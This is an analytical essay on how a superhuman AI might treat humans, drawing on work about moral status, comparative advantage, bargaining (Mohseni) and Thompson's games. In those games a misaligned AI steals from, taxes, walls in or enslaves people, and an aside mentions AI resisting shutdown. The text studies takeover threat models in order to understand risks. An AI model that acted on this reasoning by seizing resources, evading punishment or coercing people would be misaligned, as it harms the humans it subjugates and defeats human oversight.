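Agar thinks humans should expect to be unable to describe a higher status. If status depends on a way of thinking, then anyone who fully understood what it took to be a post-person could think that way, however haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Many people can say that arithmetic is incomplete, but someone who really understands the theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. So Buchanan's question would remain unanswered whether or not higher statuses exist.

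Agar argues by induction that there are probably moral statuses higher than that of persons. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more. These ranks all fall within the range of minds that humans know, and practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit, so it would be surprising if there were no further rank above persons. Agar admits that three ranks are thin evidence, but he points out that people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence extrapolate from only one inhabited planet.

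Even three cases may be an overcount, because a stone has no mind. That leaves only one observed step between minds that matter, the one from animals to persons. Treating it as a step up in moral status is itself a moral judgement, which some philosophers reject. Tom Regan held that every creature with beliefs, desires and a sense of the future has the same status, and Peter Singer gives equal weight to the like interests of humans and animals. The induction therefore gives people who agree with Regan or Singer no reason to accept its conclusion. It has some force for the majority who think humans are entitled to eat sheep because human minds are more sophisticated.

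Agar adds that humans should defer to sincere and much cleverer beings on such questions, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But a mathematician can show a doubter the proof, whereas post-persons could not show mere persons why they ranked higher, and they would benefit if mere persons believed them. Their sincerity would not make them right, since Aristotle may well have been sincere when he argued that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and were slaves by nature.

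### Whether creating them would wrong those left below

Agar thinks post-persons are possible but argues that creating them would be wrong. He assumes that they would treat mere persons exactly as morality allows, but fears that morality would allow them to sacrifice mere persons. In what McMahan calls a supreme emergency, it may be right to sacrifice a few to prevent a disaster. Agar adds the "supreme opportunity", in which a sacrifice would bring a large benefit. Humans kill monkeys, but not one another, to obtain medical advances. Persons may be safe from such treatment because they can reason, in which case they would remain safe among post-persons. Agar thinks it more likely that they are safe because nobody ranks above them, in which case the arrival of post-persons would end their protection. His reason is that at every known step humans permit the higher rank to use the lower, as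 when they feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments on monkeys.

He also doesn't expect humans to be compensated. He compares them to a monkey used in research on Parkinson's disease, which has no claim to the resulting treatment until every human patient has had it. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he concludes that people should avoid creating beings whose needs would override their own.

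If Agar is right, an AI that always did what morality required could be more dangerous to humans than one that was merely fond of them. Care for human welfare and obedience to the correct morality would then be different safeguards, and only care would reliably favour humans.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that the monkeys are a poor guide because humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. For Douglas, the right comparison is a world in which humans had always treated animals as they should, where animals might be no worse off than in a world without people. This seems right, but it makes the safety of mere persons depend on how much compensation morality demands for permissible harms, which neither Agar nor Douglas works out.

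Douglas also argues that an uncompensated harm might be outweighed. In a thought experiment, an observer can add people to a world that has all the present animals but no people. Their arrival would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would live rich lives, so it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might have even richer lives, and any who were once mere persons would have benefited directly from the enhancement.

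Ingmar Persson makes a similar complaint in *Is Agar Biased Against 'Post-persons'?* (2013). He accepts that post-persons are possible but thinks Agar counts mere persons' losses and not post-persons' gains. Agar replied that Rawlsian justice puts the worst off first, and that in a mixed society those would be the mere persons. But beings of lower moral rank may not get that priority, since people do not usually put the worst-off sheep ahead of a comfortable human. If they do get it, post-persons would owe it to mere persons and could not use them as freely as Agar fears.

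In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), one contributor compared enhancement to population growth, which reduces everyone's share of resources but does not by itself wrong anyone. The comparison works for resources, but Agar is mainly concerned with losing protection against being killed.

An ordinary person could also oppose the creation of post-persons without calling it wrong. Fabiano (2024) argues in *Persons vs. Supra-persons and the Undermining of Individual Interests* that people have reason to avoid outcomes that make their own lives worse, even if the world as a whole gains. He also doubts that higher beings would behave as well as Agar assumes. Humans are usually thought to have a higher status than other animals, yet they wrong animals more than animals harm one another.

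### Greater claims without higher status

Digital minds might have stronger claims on resources than humans even if Buchanan is right about status. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make this case in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Super-beneficiaries*. Speed is one possible cause, since a mind on fast hardware could fit far more experience into a day. If an hour of happiness counts equally whoever has it, such a mind gains more from the same electricity, and anyone who wants the greatest total welfare has a reason to give it the electricity.

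As an example, divide 100 units of electricity between one human and one digital mind, and count each unit of welfare the same whoever has it. Both get less from each further unit. The human's welfare is √*x* and the digital mind's is 10√*y*, where *x* and *y* are their shares. Total welfare is greatest when one more unit would do equal good in either place, so that

1/(2√*x*) = 10/(2√*y*), which gives *y* = 100*x*.

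| Rule | Human's share | Digital mind's share | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 70.7 | 77.8 |
| Greatest total | about 1 | about 99 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| Equal welfare | about 99 | about 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 19.9 |

The human gets 1 unit or 99 depending on the rule, although the two minds have equal status throughout. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If welfare rose with the logarithm of a share instead, with the same factor of ten between the two minds, maximizing total welfare would leave the human about 9 units. In this example, the human's position therefore depends less on status than on whether those dividing the resource aim for the highest total welfare, equal shares or equal welfare.

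Digital minds could also outweigh humans by number. If 999 digital minds no more efficient than a human join one human in sharing the 100 units equally, the human gets a tenth of a unit. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* lists number separately from efficiency, because people could create AIs much faster than humans reproduce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom sometimes conflate the two. The difference matters in practice because limits on copying would prevent digital minds from outweighing humans by number, but would do nothing about a single mind that was very efficient.

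The example assumes a fixed amount of the resource, but Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to bring enormous economic growth. Humans could then do well on a tiny share, as Hanson's retirees do, at least when it is a share of things that growth can make more plentiful.

### What a higher rank could do to a lower one

The positions differ most over what is permissible in ordinary times, because nearly all of them permit some sacrifice in a bad enough emergency. The table uses McMahan's figure of a thousand lives where a position needs a number.

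| Position | In an emergency | In ordinary times |
|---|---|---|
| One strong threshold (Buchanan) | Sacrifice a human only where it could equally sacrifice one of its own, perhaps to save a thousand | Nothing it could not do to one of its own |
| A somewhat higher status (McMahan) | Sacrifice one human to save perhaps 900 of its own | McMahan leaves this open |
| A much higher status (Agar) | Sacrifice humans before its own kind | Use humans in lethal experiments, and meet its own needs first |
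| Equal status, with resources going where they do most good | Save whichever mind has more welfare to lose | Take most of the resources |

Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in moral status might show only in emergencies. Agar replied that the known steps in status are large, like those between classes at the language school.

Equal status protects humans fully only if it comes with rights. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, could justify killing a human to benefit a super-beneficiary, even in ordinary times. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed could give the super-beneficiary most of the electricity and still forbid it to kill anyone.

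Nobody is likely to settle soon which position is correct, and that doubt could itself favour the cleverer being. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* imagines a rescuer who can save either a human or a much cleverer post-human. Saving the human is wrong if the post-human has higher status, and saving either is permissible if they are equals, so the rescuer should save the post-human. This reasoning works only if the cleverer being could not rank lower, which is doubtful for an AI that may feel nothing. It also treats always saving the post-human as harmless if the two are equals, although this leaves the human no chance of rescue, when a coin toss would give an even chance. A society that followed this advice would put humans second in every such choice for as long as the doubt lasted.

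## Humans kept because their work is useful

An AI that gave humans no moral weight might still keep them if it needed their work. The English writer Samuel Butler described such an arrangement in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed in 1863. He predicted that machines would become the superior race and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them, and to turn dead machines into new ones.

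Butler was partly joking. He also claimed that farm animals gain more happiness from the human taste for meat than they lose by it. But he saw that machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without help, and that people were already working towards this because it served their own interests. He concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately. Even while the machines needed them, humans would not have an intermediate role, since they would be kept like horses, which get hay and a stable but have no say in anything.

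### Whether a much stronger party would trade

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of the research project AI Impacts replied in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that this has little to do with strength. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, or carrying glue to a crack. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so she guesses that a colony would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day. Meat ants strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could clean that floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

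People cannot force ants to work for them, because force would leave them with only dead ants and some dirt. They miss out on trading with ants because they cannot tell ants what work they want done or what they would pay for it, and an ant might not remember a promise for five minutes. AI can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not arise.

Grace seems right that a huge difference in strength does not rule out trade. But ants can do things that humans cannot, whereas AI may one day do everything that humans can. She accepts that humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans, though she expects some niche uses to last for a while. Even a creature without skills can trade by offering to stay away. A householder would gladly put honey in the garden if every ant then left the kitchen, but not if the honey cost more than ant poison. Similarly, a superhuman AI might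 find humans easy to remove, which would limit what it offered them to stay out of its way.

Communication also makes it easier to give orders. Dogs and horses understand commands and rewards, but people own them, decide which ones breed, and feed them instead of giving them a share of what their work earns. If a working animal is too stubborn, people breed a more obedient one or switch to another species. Slaveholders in the Americas could talk to the people they enslaved and valued their skills highly, but still forced them to work.

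Paying people works better than forcing them when their effort is hard to judge. An overseer can weigh the cotton a slave picks, but he can't easily tell whether a slave who practises medicine is doing his best. This is presumably why Roman masters often let skilled slaves keep savings and buy their freedom. An AI might treat humans similarly if their best work required judgement and goodwill. But a superhuman AI would probably be better than any overseer at noticing when someone was slacking. It might also be able to raise or alter people so that they enjoyed the work, much as breeders did with sheepdogs.

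### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage, a principle the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, gives economists another reason to expect trade between unequal parties. Someone who is worse at everything can still be a useful trading partner, because the gains from trade depend on how much of one thing each side gives up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or 100 meals, and a human can produce one design or one meal. The AI gives up ten designs for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only one. If they trade at five designs per meal, a human who cooks for an hour gets five designs instead of the one they could have drawn. The AI gets a meal for five designs instead of giving up ten to cook it. Both sides are better off at any rate between one and ten designs per meal.

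This remains true however good the AI becomes, but the gain may be tiny. If the AI can cook a meal in 36 seconds, a human who cooks one meal an hour saves it at most 4.8 minutes in an eight-hour day. Now suppose that the land and energy that support the human for a day could instead run the AI for one extra hour. By taking them, the AI would lose the human's eight meals and gain a hundred. Ricardo compared trade with a situation in which each side keeps what it has without trading. He did not compare it with theft, and his principle does not imply that theft is unprofitable.

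The temptation to evict the human grows as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, a meal is still worth between one and ten designs, so the human's pay need not fall. But a full day of human cooking now saves the AI only 29 seconds, so the human could be much closer to eviction while earning as much as before.

### Smith and Restrepo on wages

The economics writer Noah Smith used comparative advantage to argue in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. Many readers took this as a promise, and two years later he reposted the piece with a reminder that he had called it only a possibility.

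In Smith's main example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor would produce only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor would give up $1,000. The human has no other work nearly as valuable and keeps the job. Smith does not think cheaper computing would change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for computing power.

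Smith's argument requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to humans. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not. If the owners of AI could easily turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith thinks something similar happened to horses. Their feed became cheaper, but city land and the labour needed to look after them became more valuable in other uses. He also mentions late nineteenth-century India, where growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

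Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting its energy use, and in the repost he recommends laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and power. He also points out that chip factories are becoming more expensive for reasons other than energy, so energy may not be the main limit on AI for a long time. But in the case that matters most here, people must rely on the government for protection because comparative advantage no longer provides it. The argument also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and Smith worries that this ownership could end.

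In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production is a likely example. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary because the economy can grow without more of it. He concludes that in the long run computers do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to humans.

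A worker is then worth only the computing power that would replace them. If one more unit of computing power adds *A* to output, and replacing a worker takes *c* units, the wage settles at

*w* = *A* × *c*.

People who compete with computers at the hardest task they can do earn what it would cost to replace them with computers. People in jobs that computers don't do earn less than their replacement would cost, because employers would switch to computers if wages rose above that cost.

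Wages therefore stay above zero, but they stop rising with output, and labour's share of output falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the computers the economy might eventually have would perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

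Smith thinks pay might keep rising as society grows richer, but in Restrepo's basic model *A* settles at a fixed value, so pay levels off. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. His equations for that economy imply that wages would rise as technology improved, though more slowly than output. Smith could therefore be right about rising pay, even if labour's share of output shrinks.

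Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a small group of workers left to live as people did before AI, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, nobody can increase total output by rearranging workers, so the group must already have been adding at least that much, and earning it, by staying. The proof fails if the group also needs land, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land. But the rents would help only people who own land, and only while the AI respects their title to it.

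Total wages can also rise while many people lose their jobs. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies that some human work keeps its value, but doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. Restrepo expects a rough transition if a lack of better algorithms is what holds the economy back. People who can do something that computers cannot would earn a large premium, then lose it all at once when computers learned the last of their tasks. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that his model depends on simplifying assumptions that fail under conditions very different from those it was made for.

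Whether an AI would gain by taking people's energy depends partly on how efficiently each side uses it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. By the estimates Restrepo cites, matching one brain would take 10 to 1,000 of these chips, drawing 7 to 700 kilowatts, while a resting human body needs about 100 watts. This comparison probably overstates humans' advantage. Language models already do some office work with far less computing than a brain is thought to perform, people also need farmland, heating and transport, and chips are still improving.

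Workers may have very little leverage even if they earn a good wage. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy Restrepo describes, "we would not be missed," which is what his title refers to.

### Mohseni's condition for trade without care

Mohseni's model concerns exactly this kind of leverage. If humans get a share *x* of the single unit of resources, their payoff is

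*u*ₕ(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which lets people live as well as before on less. The share *x*ₕ that restores the baseline satisfies *s* × *x*ₕ = 1, so

*x*ₕ = 1/*s*.

This does not depend on the exponential formula, because any payoff that rises with the product *sx* gives the same result.

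On the AI's side, κ (kappa) stands for capability, which is how much the AI produces from one unit of resources when it is fully productive. To be fully productive it must leave humans at least a share *x̄*, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. With less than that, its productivity falls to the fraction θ, its independence. Its output is therefore

- κ(1 − *x*) if humans get at least *x̄*,
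- κθ(1 − *x*) if they get less.

Setting a last symbol, α (alpha), to zero describes an AI without care.

Such an AI would gain nothing by paying humans less than *x̄*, since it would give up resources and get no useful help in return. If it pays *x̄* or more, it comes out ahead only if *x* is less than 1 − θ, as explained earlier. Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ. A share that satisfies both sides exists if and only if

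θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Capability cancels out because κ multiplies the AI's output both with and without humans. The table uses 0.05 for *x̄*, the value in Mohseni's illustrations.

| Human productivity *s* | Share humans need to match the baseline | Both sides can gain if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In the last row, people could match their old standard of living on a hundredth of the resources, but the AI has to use a twentieth to keep them working, so further growth no longer helps. If θ reaches 1, no value of *s* is high enough. Keeping people would take very few resources by then, but an AI that neither needed them nor cared about them would still lose a little by doing so. Productivity may also stop rising, because people need food and housing, and technology can reduce the land and energy these require only so far.

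Comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1, since humans add something to what the AI can do. To get back to the baseline, they must add more than the share they need. In Restrepo's model, humans add exactly labour's share of output, which falls towards zero. People there could therefore earn more than they do now and still have almost no leverage in Mohseni's sense. Restrepo assumes that people keep their wages and other property, while Mohseni asks why a stronger party would let them.

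### How much of the gain humans would get

Whether humans get enough of the gain to reach their baseline depends on the bargaining. Mohseni writes the human disagreement point as (1 − δ) times the baseline, where δ (delta) is the fraction of their old welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails. He then uses a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash. The two sides settle on the share that maximises

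(*u*ₕ − *d*ₕ)^(1−*p*) × (*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ)^*p*,

where each *u* is one side's payoff, each *d* is its disagreement point, and *p* is the AI's bargaining power. This last number, between 0 and 1, stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. When *p* is close to 1, the AI pays only enough to keep humans working or to keep them from walking away, whichever is more.

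Suppose that *s* is 10, *x̄* is 0.05 and humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. Their disagreement point is then about 0.32. A share of 0.05 gives them welfare of 0.39, so an AI with overwhelming bargaining power will give them that share and no more. They end up with 62 per cent of their pre-AI welfare, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

An AI that could not work without people would lose a great deal from any delay, so it should be in a weak position to dictate terms. Mohseni treats independence and bargaining power as separate numbers, but he also describes a path along which both rise together. On that path *s* is 3, so humans need a third of the resources. A mutually beneficial deal remains possible until the AI can do two-thirds of its work alone, but humans fall below their baseline when it can do only about a third. In a wider test of more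 than 16,000 combinations of values, both sides could have gained in 62 per cent of cases, but when the AI did not care about humans, both actually gained in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

An AI that still depends on humans could gain great bargaining power by playing them off against one another. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until none gets more than its disagreement point, no matter how badly the AI needs the work. Competition among AIs for human help would strengthen the humans' position, but no AI would give up more than 1 − θ for that help, and copies of the same model might not compete at all.

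Control over something the AI cannot get elsewhere, then, protects people. Mohseni works through a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply chain. This group stays above its baseline until the AI can do more than 92 per cent of its work alone, even if the AI does not care about the group at all. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them by the time it can do half, and perhaps sooner. The gap comes from his assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If he gives them the same figures as the elite, they do not need the AI to care about them at the halfway point.

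The Dutch company ASML already holds something like this chokepoint, because it is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its engineers and the Dutch government would have a lot of bargaining power, unlike a taxi driver. Ordinary workers could try to form a coalition, but it might have to include billions of people, and the AI could offer each of them a private deal to leave. Even if the coalition won good terms, it would have trouble holding a growing AI to them.

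### Mitochondria, horses and mules

In biology, partnerships between unequal parties can last a very long time. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food in most complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. They have lasted because their hosts need them, but they have lost nearly all of their independence. Most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which Mohseni interprets as the host gaining control, and human mitochondria keep only 37. A similar arrangement for humans would be closer to Butler's stable than to an intermediate role.

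Even this protection ends when the host acquires a substitute. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from an animal's gut, has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had already stopped relying on mitochondria for energy, but they still needed a way to assemble certain iron-sulphur clusters that cells depend on. Once they had acquired bacterial genes for that job, the lineage could lose its mitochondria completely.

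This was the first complete loss that biologists had found in any complex cell, which is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that a partner doing many difficult jobs can stay necessary for a very long time. But AI companies, unlike evolution, are deliberately looking for a substitute. Much of their work is finding out what people still do better and training systems to do it.

Horses and mules show what can happen when people deliberately look for a substitute. The United States had almost 26 million of them in 1920. Their numbers fell by 44 per cent over the next twenty years as tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Between 1940 and 1958, the remaining population fell by about three-quarters, to fewer than 3.4 million. Farmers still had some work for them, but not enough to justify feeding so many, so the decline didn't require any hostility toward the animals.

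The decline later stopped. By one count there were 5.1 million horses in the country in 2001, and people now keep them mostly for riding and sport. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this should not reassure us. Most horses had already gone, and many of the rest survived because people happened to like them. If someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, even fewer would remain.

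People should be safer from replacement by AI than horses were from replacement by tractors. Unlike horses, people can, at least for now, own land, organise strikes and vote to tax the machines that might replace them, and they also build those machines. They may therefore be able to slow down their own replacement. But most of these powers are legal or political, so they depend on someone enforcing them.

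*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a companion page to the one on horses, argues that a superintelligent AI would almost never find humans the best means to anything. In chess, a human working with a program plays better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. If an AI wanted a diversity of opinions, it could build minds that differed from one another much more than people do. This argument is about the limit of AI capability, and Grace may well be right that niche uses for humans would last for some time before AI reaches it. But the niches would have to be large to support eight billion people. If humans need a tenth of all resources to match their baseline, they have to supply more than a tenth of what the AI can produce.

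Work that people value because a human does it would give a superhuman AI little reason to keep humans. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, even though a phone could beat them, and many people might always prefer a human nurse. Mohseni reports that Sam Altman sees people's care for one another as a lasting advantage over AI. Such work could keep many people employed, but the customers are other humans, so an AI with no interest in chess or nursing would lose nothing if it stopped.

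### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its people healthy and productive, and an AI that ruled humans might keep them for the same reason. A government that relies on human soldiers also has to avoid giving orders they will refuse, though machines might carry out those orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops joined the crowds they had been ordered to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days.

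On this account, people can lose power without any AI seizing it or anyone intending that result. A company replaces its staff with machines because they are cheaper, and a ministry does so because they are faster. Organisations that keep their staff fall behind. As companies come to depend less on workers and customers, they can use their wealth to press for laws that suit them, and those laws make it easier to replace more people. Mohseni draws a similar conclusion about AI that remains an obedient tool, since ordinary people would then depend on how much its owners cared about them.

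Countries that live on oil provide some evidence. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found in 2001 that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Even if Ross is right, an oil state still needs human police, clerks and soldiers, so this evidence covers only a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

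Rich democracies already support many people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners keep their incomes after they stop working, and have often done better than the young, because they vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions can therefore keep serving people after the state stops needing those people's work or most of their taxes. But the officials who pay Norwegian pensions are Norwegians whose parents draw pensions and who expect to draw their own, while software that replaced them would have no parents to support and no old age to plan for.

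## Humans taxed by an AI that rules them

An AI strong enough to take what people produce does not need to pay them for it, but it might still choose not to take everything. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses a series of simple games to work out when it would leave them something. He grants most of what pessimists assume. The AI in his games is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its designers intended, and it gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own.

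*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented the paper as the kind of serious model that people worried about AI had mostly failed to supply, but warned against treating any single paper as conclusive. The paper's model is an argument about incentives, and its only evidence is how powerful humans have treated weaker ones.

### Punishment and escape

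In the mildest situation, governments can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI steals zinc unless it expects to be punished, in which case it buys the zinc. Humans will carry out the threat only if punishing a theft harms them less than tolerating it. Thompson accepts that they may therefore tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. Humans might do better to punish even small thefts, despite the greater immediate harm to themselves, to discourage later ones, but this game leaves out that effect because it has only one round.

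Thompson then makes the AI too strong for any government to punish, but surrounds it with equally strong rivals, each able to steal only in its own area. If the local AI takes everything people have, they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI may therefore "skim", taking enough to profit but not enough to drive people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

This works only if a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If the AIs collude, moving gains people nothing. The local AI could also stop people from leaving. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and a ruler who is losing workers may find it cheaper to build a wall than to cut taxes. An AI that no government can punish could presumably keep people in the same way, unless a rival wanted them enough to come and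 get them out.

### A ruler who expects to stay

Thompson next supposes that people cannot leave, and here he relies on the economist Mancur Olson. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) distinguishes roving bandits, who plunder a place and move on, from stationary bandits, who settle there and tax it. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but his army suppressed other bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to them.

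A bandit who passes through once has no reason to leave anything behind. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out has what Olson calls an encompassing interest. He collects a share of everything his subjects produce, so he loses money when they produce less. He takes only part of their income because they will go on working if they can keep the rest. He will also pay for things that make them more productive, such as roads. If he collects a third of national income, he will spend another dollar on roads as long as it adds at least three dollars to that income.

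Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But the ruler also takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain took about that much. A superhuman AI might come closer to this maximum than any king, because it could set a separate rate for each person and leave each one just enough to keep working.

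In Thompson's version, the AI either taxes people in every period or steals everything at once and takes whatever they produce later. Write *S* for the first theft, *T* for the tax and *s* for each later theft. He assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The AI's patience is its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now. Taxing forever is then worth

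*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ),

while stealing is worth

*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would get today by stealing. Suppose the first theft brings 10, the tax 4 and each later theft 1. For taxing to be worth at least as much as stealing, 9δ must be at least 6, so the discount factor must be at least two-thirds. At two-thirds, both choices are worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing 19, but at 0.5 taxing is worth 8 and stealing 11. The same inequality determines whether an AI with rivals will skim, except that later thefts then bring less because people have left.

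### How patient an AI would be

Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient enough to care what people could produce later, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, among others, have suggested that AI with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI that had power anyway would be more predatory, because it would care little about people's future output. Both claims could be true. Short-sightedness makes a long campaign for power less attractive, which could make rule by AI less likely, but it could also make that rule worse if it happened.

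But an AI that could last a long time would not necessarily be patient. Olson notes that a king who expects to lose power soon has the incentives of a roving bandit, and AI companies now replace their models within months. In the example above, an AI that valued the future as much as the present would still steal if it thought that each period brought more than a one-in-three chance of losing control over the humans.

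Good investments have a similar effect. Suppose an AI wants to end up with as many paperclips as possible and can increase its resources by 50 per cent each period. One unit stolen now becomes 1.5 units next period, so a unit of tax that arrives next period is worth only two-thirds of a unit now. If the AI's resources grew any faster, it would steal, unless the human output it taxed was growing too. Hanson thought an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, and at that rate even an immortal AI might steal now rather than wait for next year's taxes.

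### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so the prospect of future taxes cannot restrain it. He borrows a solution from his fellow economist Peter Leeson, who used the reports of about 20 European travellers in *Trading with Bandits* (2007) to study trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen came to inland villages for ivory, rubber and beeswax. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns and were often strong enough to rob the villagers. So the villagers left little to steal by keeping few goods in store and collecting more for a caravan only after it had paid them.

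Thompson's humans likewise produce only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can take that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. It pays in advance if

β*E* ≥ *I*,

where *E* is what the trade is worth to it, *I* is what it gets by ignoring them and doing something else, and β is its discount factor for the wait. If the trade is worth 6 and ignoring them is worth 3, then β must be at least one-half. Humans keep their promise because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. One of Leeson's middlemen took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him.

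By Thompson's own payoffs, people whom the AI pays in advance do as well as those whom a government protects, and better than those whom the AI taxes, although he says that humans fare worse in each situation than in the one before. This result depends on the AI being unable to force people to work or to take back the payment later. Leeson's villagers took much of their payment in goods such as tobacco and alcohol, which they soon used up. They also benefited from competition between caravans, since a caravan with no rivals could have paid them so little that trade left them barely better off.

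Credit protected villages poorly against middlemen who wanted slaves, because the people already existed and a village could not wait for payment before producing them, as it could with goods. An AI that wanted land, sunlight or minerals would be in the same position as those middlemen, since these exist whether or not anyone works. Even in Thompson's example, where humans can refuse to mine the zinc, the ore is already in the ground.

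### Slaves and subjects

Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. Torture would reduce what enslaved people produced, so a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract in the long run. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. That may be right, but self-interest would not protect them from cruelty that raised output. His argument also assumes that people are expensive to replace. For most of the eighteenth century, deaths among enslaved people in Jamaica outnumbered births, and planters made up the difference by buying more captives from Africa.

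Slavery also undermines the reason for taxing. In Thompson's model, later thefts bring little because people with nothing to gain stop working hard. An AI that could watch everyone and force them to work might get 5 from each later theft, more than the 4 it would get from taxing. It would then prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 6/5, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1, so even the most patient AI would enslave people.

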